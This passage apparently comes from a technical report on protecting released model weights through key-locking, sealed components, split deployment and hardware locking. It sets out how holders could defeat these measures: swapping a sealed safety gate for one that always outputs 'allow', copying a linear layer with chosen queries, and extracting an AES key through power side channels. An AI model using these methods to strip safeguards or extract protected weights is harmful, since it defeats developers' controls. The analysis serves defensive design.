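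A simple compromise for a key-locked model is for the developer to publish S as an ordinary file, as with the encrypted add-on, and lock only H. Everyone can then inspect and fine-tune S. Approved users lose more, because their key opens H in its original form. If they have adapted S to their own work, they can't expect the encrypted difference $\Delta$ to turn it into an equally well adapted H.

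This is also the best reply to the objection that obfuscation defeats the purpose of publishing weights. A lock only has to withhold one skill, and nobody promised users that they could build on it. The reply fails when a developer cannot produce S, which is when a built-in filter is attractive.

### Sealing one component

A developer might instead protect only a small part of the model and leave the rest open. In Cheng and colleagues' version, "Melange", trusted hardware or a compact piece of cryptography protects a minimal core, and ordinary software obfuscation covers everything else. The extra running time depends on the size of the core. If the core accounts for 0.1% of the computation and encryption makes it 10,000 times slower, the whole model takes about 11 times as long.

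Cheng and colleagues suggest safety gates as a possible core. However, a holder who can't read a gate can still replace it with one that always outputs "allow". Sealing helps only if the sealed part does something the attacker needs and can't easily replace.

A small component may also be easy to copy, because the holder sees every number that enters and leaves it. If the holder can feed it any numbers they like, they can copy a single linear layer with 4,096 inputs in 4,097 queries. They enter all zeros to get the constants, then set one input at a time to 1 to get that input's weights. For a component with ReLUs, they can look for inputs where the slope of the output changes abruptly. A complete language model accepts only whole tokens, which is one of the obstacles to such attacks, and sealing only one component removes it.

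In split deployment, a related compromise, the developer publishes most layers and runs the rest on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of the small models tested so far, and that it is not well understood how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the hidden share. A language model split this way has to contact the server for every word it generates, which slows it down and lets the developer cut off access.

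Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips. Casper and colleagues expect the need for specialised equipment to be a serious barrier to practical use, especially for developers with few resources. The results of Qaiss and colleagues suggest that reading weights from such a chip's power consumption would be hard. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer of a network took more than ten million measurements. But if the chip decrypts the weights with AES, an attacker would do better to extract the key, which took fewer than ten measurements in the noise-free simulation. Real chips are noisier and often have defences against this attack.

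A sealed component is most promising when it contains the skill itself and does nothing without a key. Outsiders then have no useful answers to learn from, and the open part of the model can still be fine-tuned. The modular models of Roland and colleagues come closest to this structure because they confine a category of knowledge to parts that the developer can switch off. If a skill draws mostly on the same knowledge as harmless skills, the developer would have to seal almost the whole model.
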